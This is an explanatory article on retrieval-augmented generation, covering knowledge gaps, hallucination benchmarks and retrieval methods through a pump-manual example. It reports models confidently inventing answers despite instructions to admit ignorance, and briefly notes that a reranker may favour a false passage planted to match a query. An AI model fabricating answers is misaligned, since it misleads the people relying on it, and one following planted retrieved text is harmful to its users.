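# Retrieval-augmented generation as a source of domain knowledge for language-model agents

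## What are the knowledge gap and retrieval-augmented generation?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model information that its training did not supply. A program searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, and adds what it finds to the model's input. The model then uses this material to write its answer. Companies use RAG to let a model answer questions about their internal files, and chat products that search the web before replying work on the same principle.

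A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The predictions depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. In the process, the parameters come to store facts. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of BERT, an early model that correctly fills in "pound" when the name is missing from a sentence about the currency of the United Kingdom. BERT stores this fact somewhere in its parameters rather than in a single entry, and it is hard to find out where, or what other facts are stored there. Whatever a model can recall in this way, without being given a document, is its parametric knowledge.

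A model can also take a fact from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, which includes the user's question, the conversation so far and any pasted documents. Pasting a fact into the context avoids the training needed to change the parameters, but the effect lasts only as long as the text stays there. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its 2026 models, lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, enough for several long novels but not for the archive of a large company.

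On its own, a language model only produces text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how software turns that text into action. The model writes a call to a tool, such as a search engine or a database, the surrounding program executes the call, and the result goes back into the model's context. An agent is a language model that reasons about what to do next, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it judges the task complete. Usage varies, and Weber applies the word "agent" to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response. The narrower sense matters more for retrieval, because an agent that works in steps can search again after a bad result.

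### Four kinds of gap

The knowledge gap is the difference between what a task requires and what the model learned in training. Some knowledge is missing because it is too recent. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). GPT-6 Astra cannot recall that proof, however good it is at mathematics. Anthropic warns about the same limit in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page that lists a cutoff for each model.

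Other facts are old and public but rare, like a figure in one table of one long report. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*, collected 15,000 human-written questions about 5,859 real PDF documents and put a test set of 1,452 of them to nine models. When the models saw only the question, their accuracy on tables was between 1.6 and 4.2%. Secrecy cannot explain that, since the PDFs came from the open web. (Some questions may also be hard to pin down without the document beside them, which would lower the scores for a different reason.)

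A model may also lack knowledge because the material is private. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) mention a client's files in their survey of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. Another example is a service manual that exists only on a company's servers. Developers also remove some knowledge deliberately. For example, a developer might filter detailed protocols for growing dangerous viruses out of the training data so that the model cannot help anyone make a weapon. The developer wants this gap, and a search tool that retrieves the protocols would undo the filtering.

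These examples all concern facts, but a model can also lack a procedure. For example, a model could have every fact about a pump, including which fault code means low pressure, and still get wrong the order in which a technician at a particular plant shuts off the pump, releases the pressure and signs the job off. OpenAI lists file search and web search for GPT-6 Astra separately from "skills", which are packages of written instructions that an agent can load when it needs them for a kind of task. Missing procedures are probably harder to notice than missing facts, because a question about a fault code contains the code, which is an obvious search term, but it may not mention the plant's sign-off rules.

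### One question, from start to finish

Suppose a bottling plant runs forty pumps, and the only explanation of their fault codes is in a 300-page service manual that has never left the plant's servers. A technician asks the plant's maintenance agent: "Pump 7 has stopped with fault code E-4107. What should I do?" According to page 212 of the manual, E-4107 means that pressure in the seal-flush line, which keeps the pump's shaft seal clean and cool, stayed too low for thirty seconds. The technician should isolate the pump, clean the strainer in the flush line, and check the pressure before restarting. Page 214 covers a similar-looking code, E-4170, which means that the motor has overheated.

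Without the manual, the model can say that it does not recognise the code, or it can guess. A guess that the motor overheated might sound plausible, because pumps do stop for that reason.

With RAG in its basic form, which Weber sets out step by step, the work starts long before the question arrives:

1. A program extracts the manual's text and splits it into passages, the pieces that a search can return.
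2. An embedding model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A database stores the lists.
3. When the technician asks the question, the same embedding model converts the question into a list too.
4. The retriever, the program that ranks passages by their match to a query, returns the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. Say it returns three: the entry for E-4107, the entry for E-4170, and a general page about seal flushing.
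5. The system inserts the three passages into the prompt together with the question.
6. The model writes its answer: low flush pressure, isolate pump 7, clean the strainer, check the pressure, see page 212.

The answer is grounded, meaning that the supplied documents support its claims, and the technician can check them on page 212. The entry for E-4170 is a distractor, a passage that resembles the query but does not help answer it. If the model had used that entry, it would have cited a real page of the right manual but sent the technician to inspect a motor that had no fault.

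In this basic form, the language model first runs in step 6. As Weber points out, it plays no part in the search and only writes an answer from the material it receives.

### Where the method came from

REALM, which Guu and colleagues at Google Research published in February 2020, already retrieved documents before making each prediction. They trained the retriever and the language model together. No one had to label which documents were useful, because training raised a document's score whenever it made the correct answer more probable than the retrieved documents did on average. REALM answered questions by copying a stretch of words from a document.

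Three months later Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name and had the model write its answers freely. Their simpler variant scores a possible answer *y* to a question *x* by adding up over the *k* best-ranked documents *z*:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the weight the retriever gives a document for this question. The second is the probability that the model would produce the answer when given that document. An answer scores well when heavily weighted documents make it likely, and a document with a low weight has little influence, whatever it contains.

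The RAG system retrieved text from the December 2018 Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, it gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time. T5-11B, which used parametric knowledge alone, scored 34.5%, although it was far larger than the 400-million-parameter model that wrote the RAG system's answers.

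A smaller experiment in the same paper shows the purpose of retrieval more directly, because Lewis and colleagues changed the system's answers by replacing its documents, without retraining it. They listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, built a second index from the 2016 version of Wikipedia, and asked the system who held each post. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the wrong year's index, accuracy dropped to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders.

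Later systems extended the idea. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) credits one of them, RETRO, with showing that a model with a large external store of text can match a larger model, which suggests that some knowledge need not be stored in the parameters.

The biggest change since 2020 is in who controls the search. Lewis and colleagues fixed the sequence in advance, with one search per question, and many systems still work that way. In agentic retrieval, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and where, and when to stop. Suppose the entry for E-4107 ends with a reference to a strainer part number in Appendix C. A single fixed search gives the model only the first results, while an agent can look up Appendix C and then query the stockroom database for the part. Tang and colleagues note that several rounds of searching do not make a system agentic, since a designer can script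 the rounds. They also think a fixed sequence may be cheaper and more reliable for simple questions, which probably include the first half of the technician's problem.

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 830 difficult questions and gave them a fixed corpus of about 100,000 documents to search. The median number of searches per question ranged from 14 to 33 across the agents.

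### Telling failed search from failed use

When the maintenance agent gives a wrong answer about E-4107, the usual way to tell whether the search missed page 212 or the model misread it is to run the same task under three conditions. The model gets no documents in the closed-book condition, whatever the system found in the retrieved condition, and the necessary documents, here page 212, in the gold condition. If the model fails with the retrieved passages but succeeds with page 212, the retriever is the first thing to check. If it fails even with page 212, a better retriever will not help.

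Tang and colleagues recommend this comparison and cite FRAMES, a set of test questions from *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (2024), as an example. Sourati and colleagues report recent figures. In their retrieval condition, they gave each model the three top-ranked pages of the relevant PDF. They gave partly correct answers half a point.

| Model | Closed-book (%) | Retrieved (%) | Gold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
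| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 74.9 | 81.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 72.5 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 | 51.7 | 70.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1 | 37.1 | 39.1 |

Retrieval raises Claude Opus 5.5's score by more than 50 points, and perfect retrieval would add about seven more. The model loses the remaining 18 points even with the right pages already in its context, so reading the pages is a bigger problem than finding them. This is even more true of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model that better search could hardly help.

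The seven points probably understate how much search fails in ordinary use. The retriever in this test only had to search inside the correct PDF, and the chart questions came from single-page documents, which needed no search. At a plant with a thousand manuals, the retriever would first have to find the right manual.

Search failures explain only part of the difference between the retrieved and gold columns. Sourati and colleagues checked the cases in which the three retrieved pages included every gold page. In those cases, the gap was small for the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra. The Gemini models still did substantially worse than with the gold pages, and they often cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. The averages are therefore only a starting point, and a careful evaluation also records whether the necessary passage was retrieved for each question.

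The closed-book column helps avoid a different mistake, crediting retrieval for an answer the model could already recall. On Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer. Tang and colleagues warn that a correct answer in the gold condition can also come from parametric knowledge, and they describe a stricter test that removes or contradicts the evidence to see whether the answer changes. Recall is easier to rule out with private documents. No model was trained on the plant's manual, so a correct answer about E-4107 has to come from page 212 unless it is a lucky guess.

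An agent's search record can be used to diagnose each of its errors. Liu, Zhu and colleagues call a wrong answer a "retrieval gap" if the agent never found a gold document and a "utilization gap" if it found at least one. Retrieval gaps made up between 51.6 and 64.1% of the errors for five of the six agents. The exception was Kimi K2.6, for which 52% of errors were utilization gaps, although its overall accuracy was within a point of DeepSeek V4 Pro's (69.2 against 68.6%). Accuracy alone doesn't show that Kimi K2.6 has more to gain from using its documents better, while DeepSeek V4 Pro has more to gain from better searching.

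In that scheme, however, "found" may mean only that the agent saw a snippet of the document. Searches in the setup that Liu, Zhu and colleagues used returned snippets of at most 512 tokens, and the agent had to make a separate call to open the full document. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) studied agents that retrieve candidate snippets and then answer without opening any of them, a failure distinct from both a failed search and a misreading. Requiring agents to read something between searching and answering raised accuracy by 14.9 to 19.9 points on the runs that would otherwise have skipped the reading.

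## Why do language models lack specialised knowledge, and can they tell?

A model cannot recall the bottling plant's service manual because the manual was never in its training data. But models also make mistakes about many facts that have been on the public web for years. Whether a model learns such a fact depends partly on when the fact appeared and largely on how many documents repeat it.

### Why the cutoff is not a single date

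A model's knowledge is usually some months old when the model is released. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released ten months later, in November.

The training cutoff a developer states for a model can be misleading. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) estimated models' effective cutoffs, the dates when their knowledge of a particular source ends. They collected monthly versions of Wikipedia articles going back several years and measured how well each model predicted the wording of each version. A model predicts text more accurately if it trained on that text or something close to it, so the best-predicted month indicates which version the model mostly learned from. For several models, that month was well before the stated cutoff.

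Cheng and colleagues traced the difference to how developers assemble training data. Much of it comes from web crawls, and a crawl made in 2023 picks up many pages written years earlier, including old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers try to delete duplicates, but their programs miss copies that differ slightly, so several old versions of an article can remain alongside one new version.

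The effective cutoff can therefore differ by subject. Suppose that in February 2026 a regulator changed the rules for isolating pumps. A model with an April 2026 cutoff may have trained on a few announcements of the new rules and ten years of web pages explaining the old ones, so it could easily give the old rules. An agent that compared the date of the change with the official cutoff would conclude that it didn't need to search.

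### Facts that few documents repeat

Most facts belong to the "long tail": each appears in only a few documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how much this affects what models learn. They used a program to identify the people, places and things mentioned in each document of several training corpora, and in thousands of trivia questions and their answers. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence as relevant. This count is crude because a document can mention both without saying that Dante was born there.

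Accuracy was still strongly related to the number of relevant training documents. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten training documents were relevant, and more than 55% when around ten thousand were. Questions about common facts might simply be easier, so Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model after deleting the relevant documents for some questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell, which suggests that the documents themselves improved accuracy. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, the researchers estimated that a model would need about 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM, to match people on questions about rare facts.

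In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from a database of facts, and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects and improved little on obscure ones. Retrieval helped most where the models were weakest, and much smaller models with retrieval could beat GPT-3 without it on questions about obscure subjects.

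On popular subjects, however, retrieval could hurt. When Mallen and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 a passage from Wikipedia, the passage corrected the model's answer on 17% of all questions but turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 10%. In most of the latter cases, the retriever had returned a passage that did not contain the answer, and the model followed it anyway. Mallen and colleagues got better results by retrieving only for subjects below a popularity threshold. This rule doesn't require the model to judge what it knows, but it does require a measure of popularity such as page views, which is not published for specialised subjects like pump fault codes.

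Those experiments used models that are now several generations old. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a newer test, with 6,000 questions that an AI agent wrote from authoritative sources in law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. The questions were designed so that only an expert in the field could answer them, and the models had no access to documents or tools. The best accuracy rose from 39% in November 2025 to 67.2% by September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 achieved the higher score, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the test.

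Obscure facts turned out to be easier for models to learn than the 2023 extrapolation implied. The extrapolation depended on training data and methods staying as they were for BLOOM, and developers have changed both. Among open models, whose parameter counts are public, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were still more accurate.

The recency of the facts explains little of the remaining third. Fewer than 2% of the original questions concern facts that first became public in 2025, so a model trained in 2026 could in principle have learned the answers to nearly all the questions. Models' strength also varied by field. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall, so the overall ranking would be of little help to a plant choosing a model for its technicians.

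### How much the parameters can hold

A model might also lack a fact because its parameters have no room for it. The knowledge-capacity part of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) estimates how much they can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen birth dates, employers and universities. Because they had generated the facts, they knew exactly how much information the text contained. They measured it in bits. One bit records a yes-or-no choice, and a birthday, which is one of 365 days, takes about 8.5 bits.

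Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, which they estimated was more than the factual content of English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The largest models today should have room for many service manuals.

But the two-bit figure holds only if each fact appears about 1,000 times during training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about one bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training data was junk, models given the same 100 exposures stored about a twentieth as much as they did without the junk. A real manual might appear on the web once, among billions of unrelated pages. Too little repetition therefore probably limits specialised knowledge more than storage capacity does, although these results come from small models and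 artificial biographies and may not carry over exactly to large models trained on real text.

### Why a model guesses

A language model that lacks a fact often states a false one with confidence, which is called hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives this behaviour from the statistics of training. Its argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't infer from anything else in the data.

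Suppose the training text contains many statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday in the text.

1. Pick one of the statements at random and hide it. In 20% of cases, the rest of the text contains nothing about that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, if another statement arrived from the same source, there would be about a 20% chance that it concerned a birthday missing from the training text entirely. (Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.)
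2. For a missing birthday the model can only guess, and a guess is right one time in 365.
3. Training rewards the model for imitating text that states birthdays outright and seldom admits ignorance. So the model states one too.
4. If people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, the model is wrong about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of the time.

Kalai and colleagues prove a bound of this form, which holds with high probability:

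$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \varepsilon_N - \delta$$

Here *s* is the share of statements whose fact appears once, and *E* is the number of possible wrong answers. The term ε<sub>N</sub> shrinks towards zero as the number of training statements *N* grows, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ on average from those of the training text. With *s* = 0.20, *E* = 364, a very large *N* and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 19.4%.

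In the example, the errors fall on people the model never read about. The facts seen once are used to estimate how many such people there are, so the claim is not that models forget facts they saw once. The result assumes that each fact has one correct answer that no pattern reveals, whereas real fault codes are often partly systematic (codes beginning with E-41 might all concern the seal system). It also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. Technicians ask about obscure parts far more often than web pages mention them, so more than 20% of their questions would concern facts missing from that text.

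The assumption about δ is the one that developers can change. A model that answered "I don't know" to every unfamiliar name would make none of these errors, but its output would no longer resemble the training text, so δ would be large and the bound would no longer imply a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is avoidable, and they blame its persistence on how developers score models. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing.

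One proposal is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

### How well current models recognise their gaps

AA-Omniscience applies a version of this idea. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces a sample question about the year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The model receives instructions that admitting it does not know, or that it needs more context or tools, is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues subtract the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones and express the result as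 a percentage of all questions, so the index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, so guessing improves the expected score whenever the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

They also report a hallucination rate, which is easy to misunderstand. It is the share of incorrect answers among the questions that the model did *not* get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

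A rate of 80% means that a model gives a wrong answer in 80% of the cases where it lacks the right one, not in 80% of all cases. The table shows results on the original questions, taken from Jackson and colleagues, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* and Artificial Analysis. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model | Correct (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong answers, as % of all questions |
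|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 81 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 58 | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54 | 88 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2 | 72.6 | 24 |

Wrong answers have become much rarer, mainly because the newer models know more. When Claude Fable 5.1 lacks an answer, it is still more likely to invent one than to admit it, even though the instructions warn against that. (The Claude Fable 5 figures describe a pair of models, since Artificial Analysis (2026) found that an older one, Opus 4.8, stepped in on 9% of the questions.)

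Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of questions, more than most models. Compared with Claude Fable 5, it gained 1.8 points in both correct and wrong answers, so its index score stayed the same. A model's score can even improve while it hallucinates more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the index than Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Lack of recent training data does not explain that rate, since *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the model's cutoff as May 2026.

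Some developers have taken the opposite approach. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy and, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has 3,000 left. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an index score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its index score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly. If Kalai's 90% threshold applied and neither model changed its replies, Gemini 4 Carbon would still score above zero and Claude Fable 5.1 would score far below it.

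A model's knowledge and its ability to tell what it knows can evidently improve separately. On an older Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an index score of 33 and was not among the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which had 56% accuracy. It must therefore have answered at most 23% of the questions wrongly, compared with about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, without knowing noticeably more. Jackson and colleagues likewise found that larger models did not consistently hallucinate less.

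In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave a description that matched the facts for 38.8% of the test's subjects. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and declined the remaining 31%, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7% and hardly ever declined. Declining often makes a model less useful, though, and GPT-5-Mini declined about half the questions in that test. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on one AA-Omniscience leaderboard. That model has only about a billion parameters and probably achieves this rate by declining nearly everything.

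Other closed-book tests penalise guessing less. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, by removing errors and duplicates from an earlier OpenAI test. Their main score, F1, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A guess raises F1 whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model when the test launched in September 2025, scored 55.6, so any guess with more than a 28% chance of being right would have raised its score. A high F1 is decent evidence that a model has knowledge, but weaker evidence that it can tell when it doesn't know an answer.

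OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions in AA-Omniscience, which may favour related models, and all the questions are in English. The test's creators also chose difficult questions, so its hallucination rates should not be read as error rates in everyday use. But ordinary users seldom tell a model that not answering is better than answering wrongly, and without that instruction models may well guess more.

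### An unnoticed gap gives no reason to search

When a language model admits that it doesn't know something, an agent can search for the answer, which a chatbot without tools cannot do. A reply that more context or tools are needed, which AA-Omniscience counts as not attempted, should trigger such a search. Suppose an agent searched only when its underlying model would otherwise have declined to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 did not correctly answer 32.8% of the original questions, including 6.6% that it declined, so an agent using it would search for only about one in five of the answers it lacked. The proportion could be almost nine in ten for an agent using Gemini 4 Carbon, based on that model's replies to the revised test.

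The confidence needed to justify a guess also rises once search is available. Under AA-Omniscience's scoring, a guess with a 55% chance of being right is worth making. But a maintenance agent that could open the manual for a fraction of a cent should check it rather than give a technician an answer that is only 55% likely to be right.

The technician's question about E-4107 is fairly safe, because the code looks unfamiliar and the model is likely to search for it. A question about how tightly to bolt the seal housing is more dangerous. The model has read typical figures for similar pumps and can easily give one of them, even if this manufacturer specifies something else. Jackson and colleagues point out that agents with poor self-knowledge call tools they do not need and ignore tools they do. They suggest that a less knowledgeable model with good self-knowledge may suit such work. Claude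 Haiku 4.5 answered only 16% of their questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%.

An agent that can search still needs parametric knowledge, because the model has to understand a question before it can write a good query. Jackson and colleagues give the example of acronyms. If a technician writes "DE bearing" and the model does not know that "DE" means "drive end", it may search for the wrong thing.

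Developers have tried asking the model whether it can answer the question and retrieving only if it says it cannot. This takes little compute, but Tang and colleagues observe that it relies on the model's unreliable self-assessment. They describe an alternative called Rowen, which rephrases the question, asks it in other languages or of other models, and searches if the answers differ. Differing answers are a more robust sign of a gap in knowledge than self-assessment, but a widespread misconception could still produce the same wrong answer every time.

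A designer can also avoid the problem by making the agent search on every question, or can train it to make better search decisions. Searching every time takes time and money, and Mallen's GPT-3 experiment showed that it can replace a correct answer with a wrong one when the retriever returns the wrong passage. It is hard to learn from the mistakes of an agent that chooses when to search because, as Tang and colleagues note, finding out whether it was right to skip a search requires running the search.

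## How does a retriever find the right passage?

Long before a question arrives, a program splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When the agent searches, the system forms a query, ranks the passages, often reorders the best few dozen, and inserts the top ones into the prompt. The right passage can be lost at any of these steps, and no later step in the same search can recover it.

### Splitting and indexing

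The simplest splitting program cuts the text every few hundred tokens, with some overlap between neighbouring passages. Tang and colleagues point out that this splits ideas midway, so the embedding represents a fragment. In the manual, a cut might fall just before the instruction to check the flush pressure. The technician would get the right entry, clean the strainer, and restart pump 7 without checking the pressure.

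Other methods place the cuts by content. LumberChunker, for example, uses a language model to find where the subject changes. Late chunking runs the whole document through the embedding model before dividing it, so each passage's embedding also reflects the surrounding text. The embedding of a passage that begins "This fault" can then include some information from the heading "E-4107" above it.

Making every passage longer doesn't work either, because embedding models read a limited amount of text. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) set one model to read the first 350 tokens of each document and another to read the first 512, so any later text had no effect on the embedding. *BRIGHT+* (2025) offers some evidence that better passages help. It used language models to clean and re-split the documents of a difficult search benchmark. Several retrievers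 then did better, and so did the answers written from their results. Because the cleaning and splitting changed together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

The index for word search lists the passages that contain each word. The index for embedding search stores each passage's embedding as a vector, or list of numbers. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that web-scale services usually shorten or round these vectors to save space and time, which discards some detail.

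A designer can also add text to each document before indexing it. Doc2query, for example, generates questions people are likely to ask about a document and appends them, so that a technician's question can match a manual that only states facts. This is worthwhile when the corpus is stable and people ask predictable questions.

More elaborate indexes record how passages relate. RAPTOR builds a tree by grouping similar passages, summarising each group, and then grouping and summarising the summaries. Microsoft's GraphRAG uses a language model to extract people, things and the relations between them from the text, links them in a graph, and summarises each densely connected region. Both methods require a language model to process the whole corpus before anyone asks a question, and any omissions in the summaries or errors in the extraction remain in the index.

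Tang and colleagues think such structures help only when the reasoning a task needs follows the structure and the structure supplies something a similarity search cannot. A graph would add nothing for E-4107. It could help with "Which other pumps use the same strainer as pump 7?", where the answer is scattered across many parts lists. A tree could help with "What usually causes seal failures?", which no single passage answers.

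### Forming the query

The technician's own words may make a poor query. A model can rewrite them or split a compound question into several searches. It can also write a hypothetical answer and search with that. This method, called HyDE, is based on the idea that a document looks more like an answer than a question.

The retriever can match details the model invented. If the model guesses that pump 7 stopped because its motor overheated, the hypothetical answer will resemble the entry for E-4170, and the search will return a real page that seems to confirm the guess. Tang and colleagues observe that the loss shows up only as a weaker answer, with no trace of where it happened.

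### Matching words

The classic way to rank passages by shared words is a formula called BM25. A common version scores a passage *p* for a query *q* by adding up a contribution from each query word *t*:

$$\text{BM25}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_{t,p}\,(k_1+1)}{f_{t,p}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\dfrac{|p|}{L}\right)}$$

The logarithm measures how rare the word is, where *N* is the number of passages in the corpus and *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number that contain the word. Suppose the manual has 900 passages, of which 2 contain "E-4107" and 600 contain "pump". The logarithm is about 5.9 for the code and 0.4 for "pump", so a match on the code counts more than fourteen times as much.

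The fraction depends on *f<sub>t,p</sub>*, the number of times the word occurs in the passage. The setting *k*<sub>1</sub> limits the benefit of repetition. With *k*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9, the value Wikum and colleagues used, the fraction in a passage of average length is 1 for one occurrence, 1.31 for two and 1.74 for ten, and it always stays below 1.9. The setting *b* controls the correction for length, where |*p*| is the length of the passage and *L* is the average length. A long passage is more likely to contain any given word by chance, so with *b* = 0.4 a single occurrence in a passage of twice the average length counts for 0.84 instead of 1.

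BM25 suits the technician's question well because it matches exact words. The entry for E-4170 gets no points for resembling E-4107. An agent that searches files with shell commands relies on the same kind of exact match. But if the technician writes "no water is getting to the seal" and the manual has "insufficient flush pressure", the two descriptions share no useful word, so BM25 has little basis for matching them. Even typing "E4107" without the hyphen could prevent a match, depending on how the program divides text into words.

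### Matching meaning

Embedding search, also called dense retrieval, handles the paraphrase better. The score is the inner product of the query's embedding *E*(*q*) and the passage's stored vector *v<sub>p</sub>*, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

$$s(q,p)=\langle E(q),v_p\rangle=\sum_{i=1}^{d}E(q)_i\,v_{p,i}$$

Here *d* is the number of dimensions, the length of each list. In a toy example with *d* = 2, suppose the question about water has the vector (0.8, 0.6), the entry on flush pressure has (0.6, 0.8) and the entry on the overheated motor has (0.96, −0.28). The entry on flush pressure ranks first because it scores 0.96, while the entry on the overheated motor scores 0.60.

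The model learns to produce the similar lists by training on pairs of questions and passages that answer them. Developers adjust it until each question scores higher with its own passage than with the others. The model learns that "water" and "flush" can go together, but it probably learns nothing about the difference between E-4107 and E-4170, two arbitrary strings that look alike and occur in similar sentences. Tang and colleagues therefore consider word search safer for identifiers, proper names and code.

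A single vector also has to summarise everything in a passage before anyone knows the question. ColBERT, a multi-vector method, keeps a vector for every token. It finds the most similar passage token for each query token, then adds up those similarities to score the passage. This preserves much more detail, but the index has to hold many vectors per passage.

### Combining and reordering the results

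Many systems run BM25 and embedding search side by side and merge the two lists. The scores are on different scales, so a popular method called reciprocal rank fusion uses only the ranks:

$$\text{RRF}(p)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_r(p)}$$

Suppose the entry for E-4107 comes 1st in the BM25 list and 10th in the embedding list. It scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307. The entry for E-4170, a distractor, comes 3rd in both lists because it shares most of the ordinary words and much of the meaning. It scores 2/63 = 0.0317, so it ranks above the entry for E-4107.

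The constant 60 causes this by making the top ranks worth nearly the same, so agreement between the lists matters more than first place in one. A passage that ranks first in one list and is missing from the other scores 0.0164, less than a passage that ranks 61st in both. Agreement is usually a good sign, and Tang and colleagues call hybrid search a robust default because its two search methods fail on different questions. For a corpus full of codes, however, a designer might give BM25 more weight and test the setting on real questions.

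A reranker, a model that reads the question and a candidate passage together, can correct the mistake by detecting that their codes differ. It can't do this work before the question arrives, so it is too slow to run on a whole corpus. In the standard arrangement, which *Reproducing Adaptive Reranking for Reasoning-Intensive IR* (2026) uses as a baseline, BM25 fetches 50 or 100 candidates and a neural model scores each of them. The reranker therefore never sees a passage that BM25 ranked below the cutoff. It also scores relevance without checking whether a passage is true, so it may well favour a false one that someone planted to match the question.

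### Putting the passages into the prompt

Lewis and colleagues' original RAG system averaged the model's answers over the *k* retrieved documents, giving each document *z* its own weight. The weights came from the retriever's inner products, rescaled so that they add up to one:

$$p(z\mid x)=\frac{e^{s(x,z)}}{\sum_{z'\in\text{top-}k}e^{s(x,z')}}$$

Suppose the weights are 0.6 for the E-4107 entry, 0.3 for the E-4170 entry and 0.1 for the general page on seal flushing. If the model would answer "clean the strainer" with probability 0.9 after reading only the first, 0.05 after only the second and 0.4 after only the third, the overall probability is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.4), or about 0.6.

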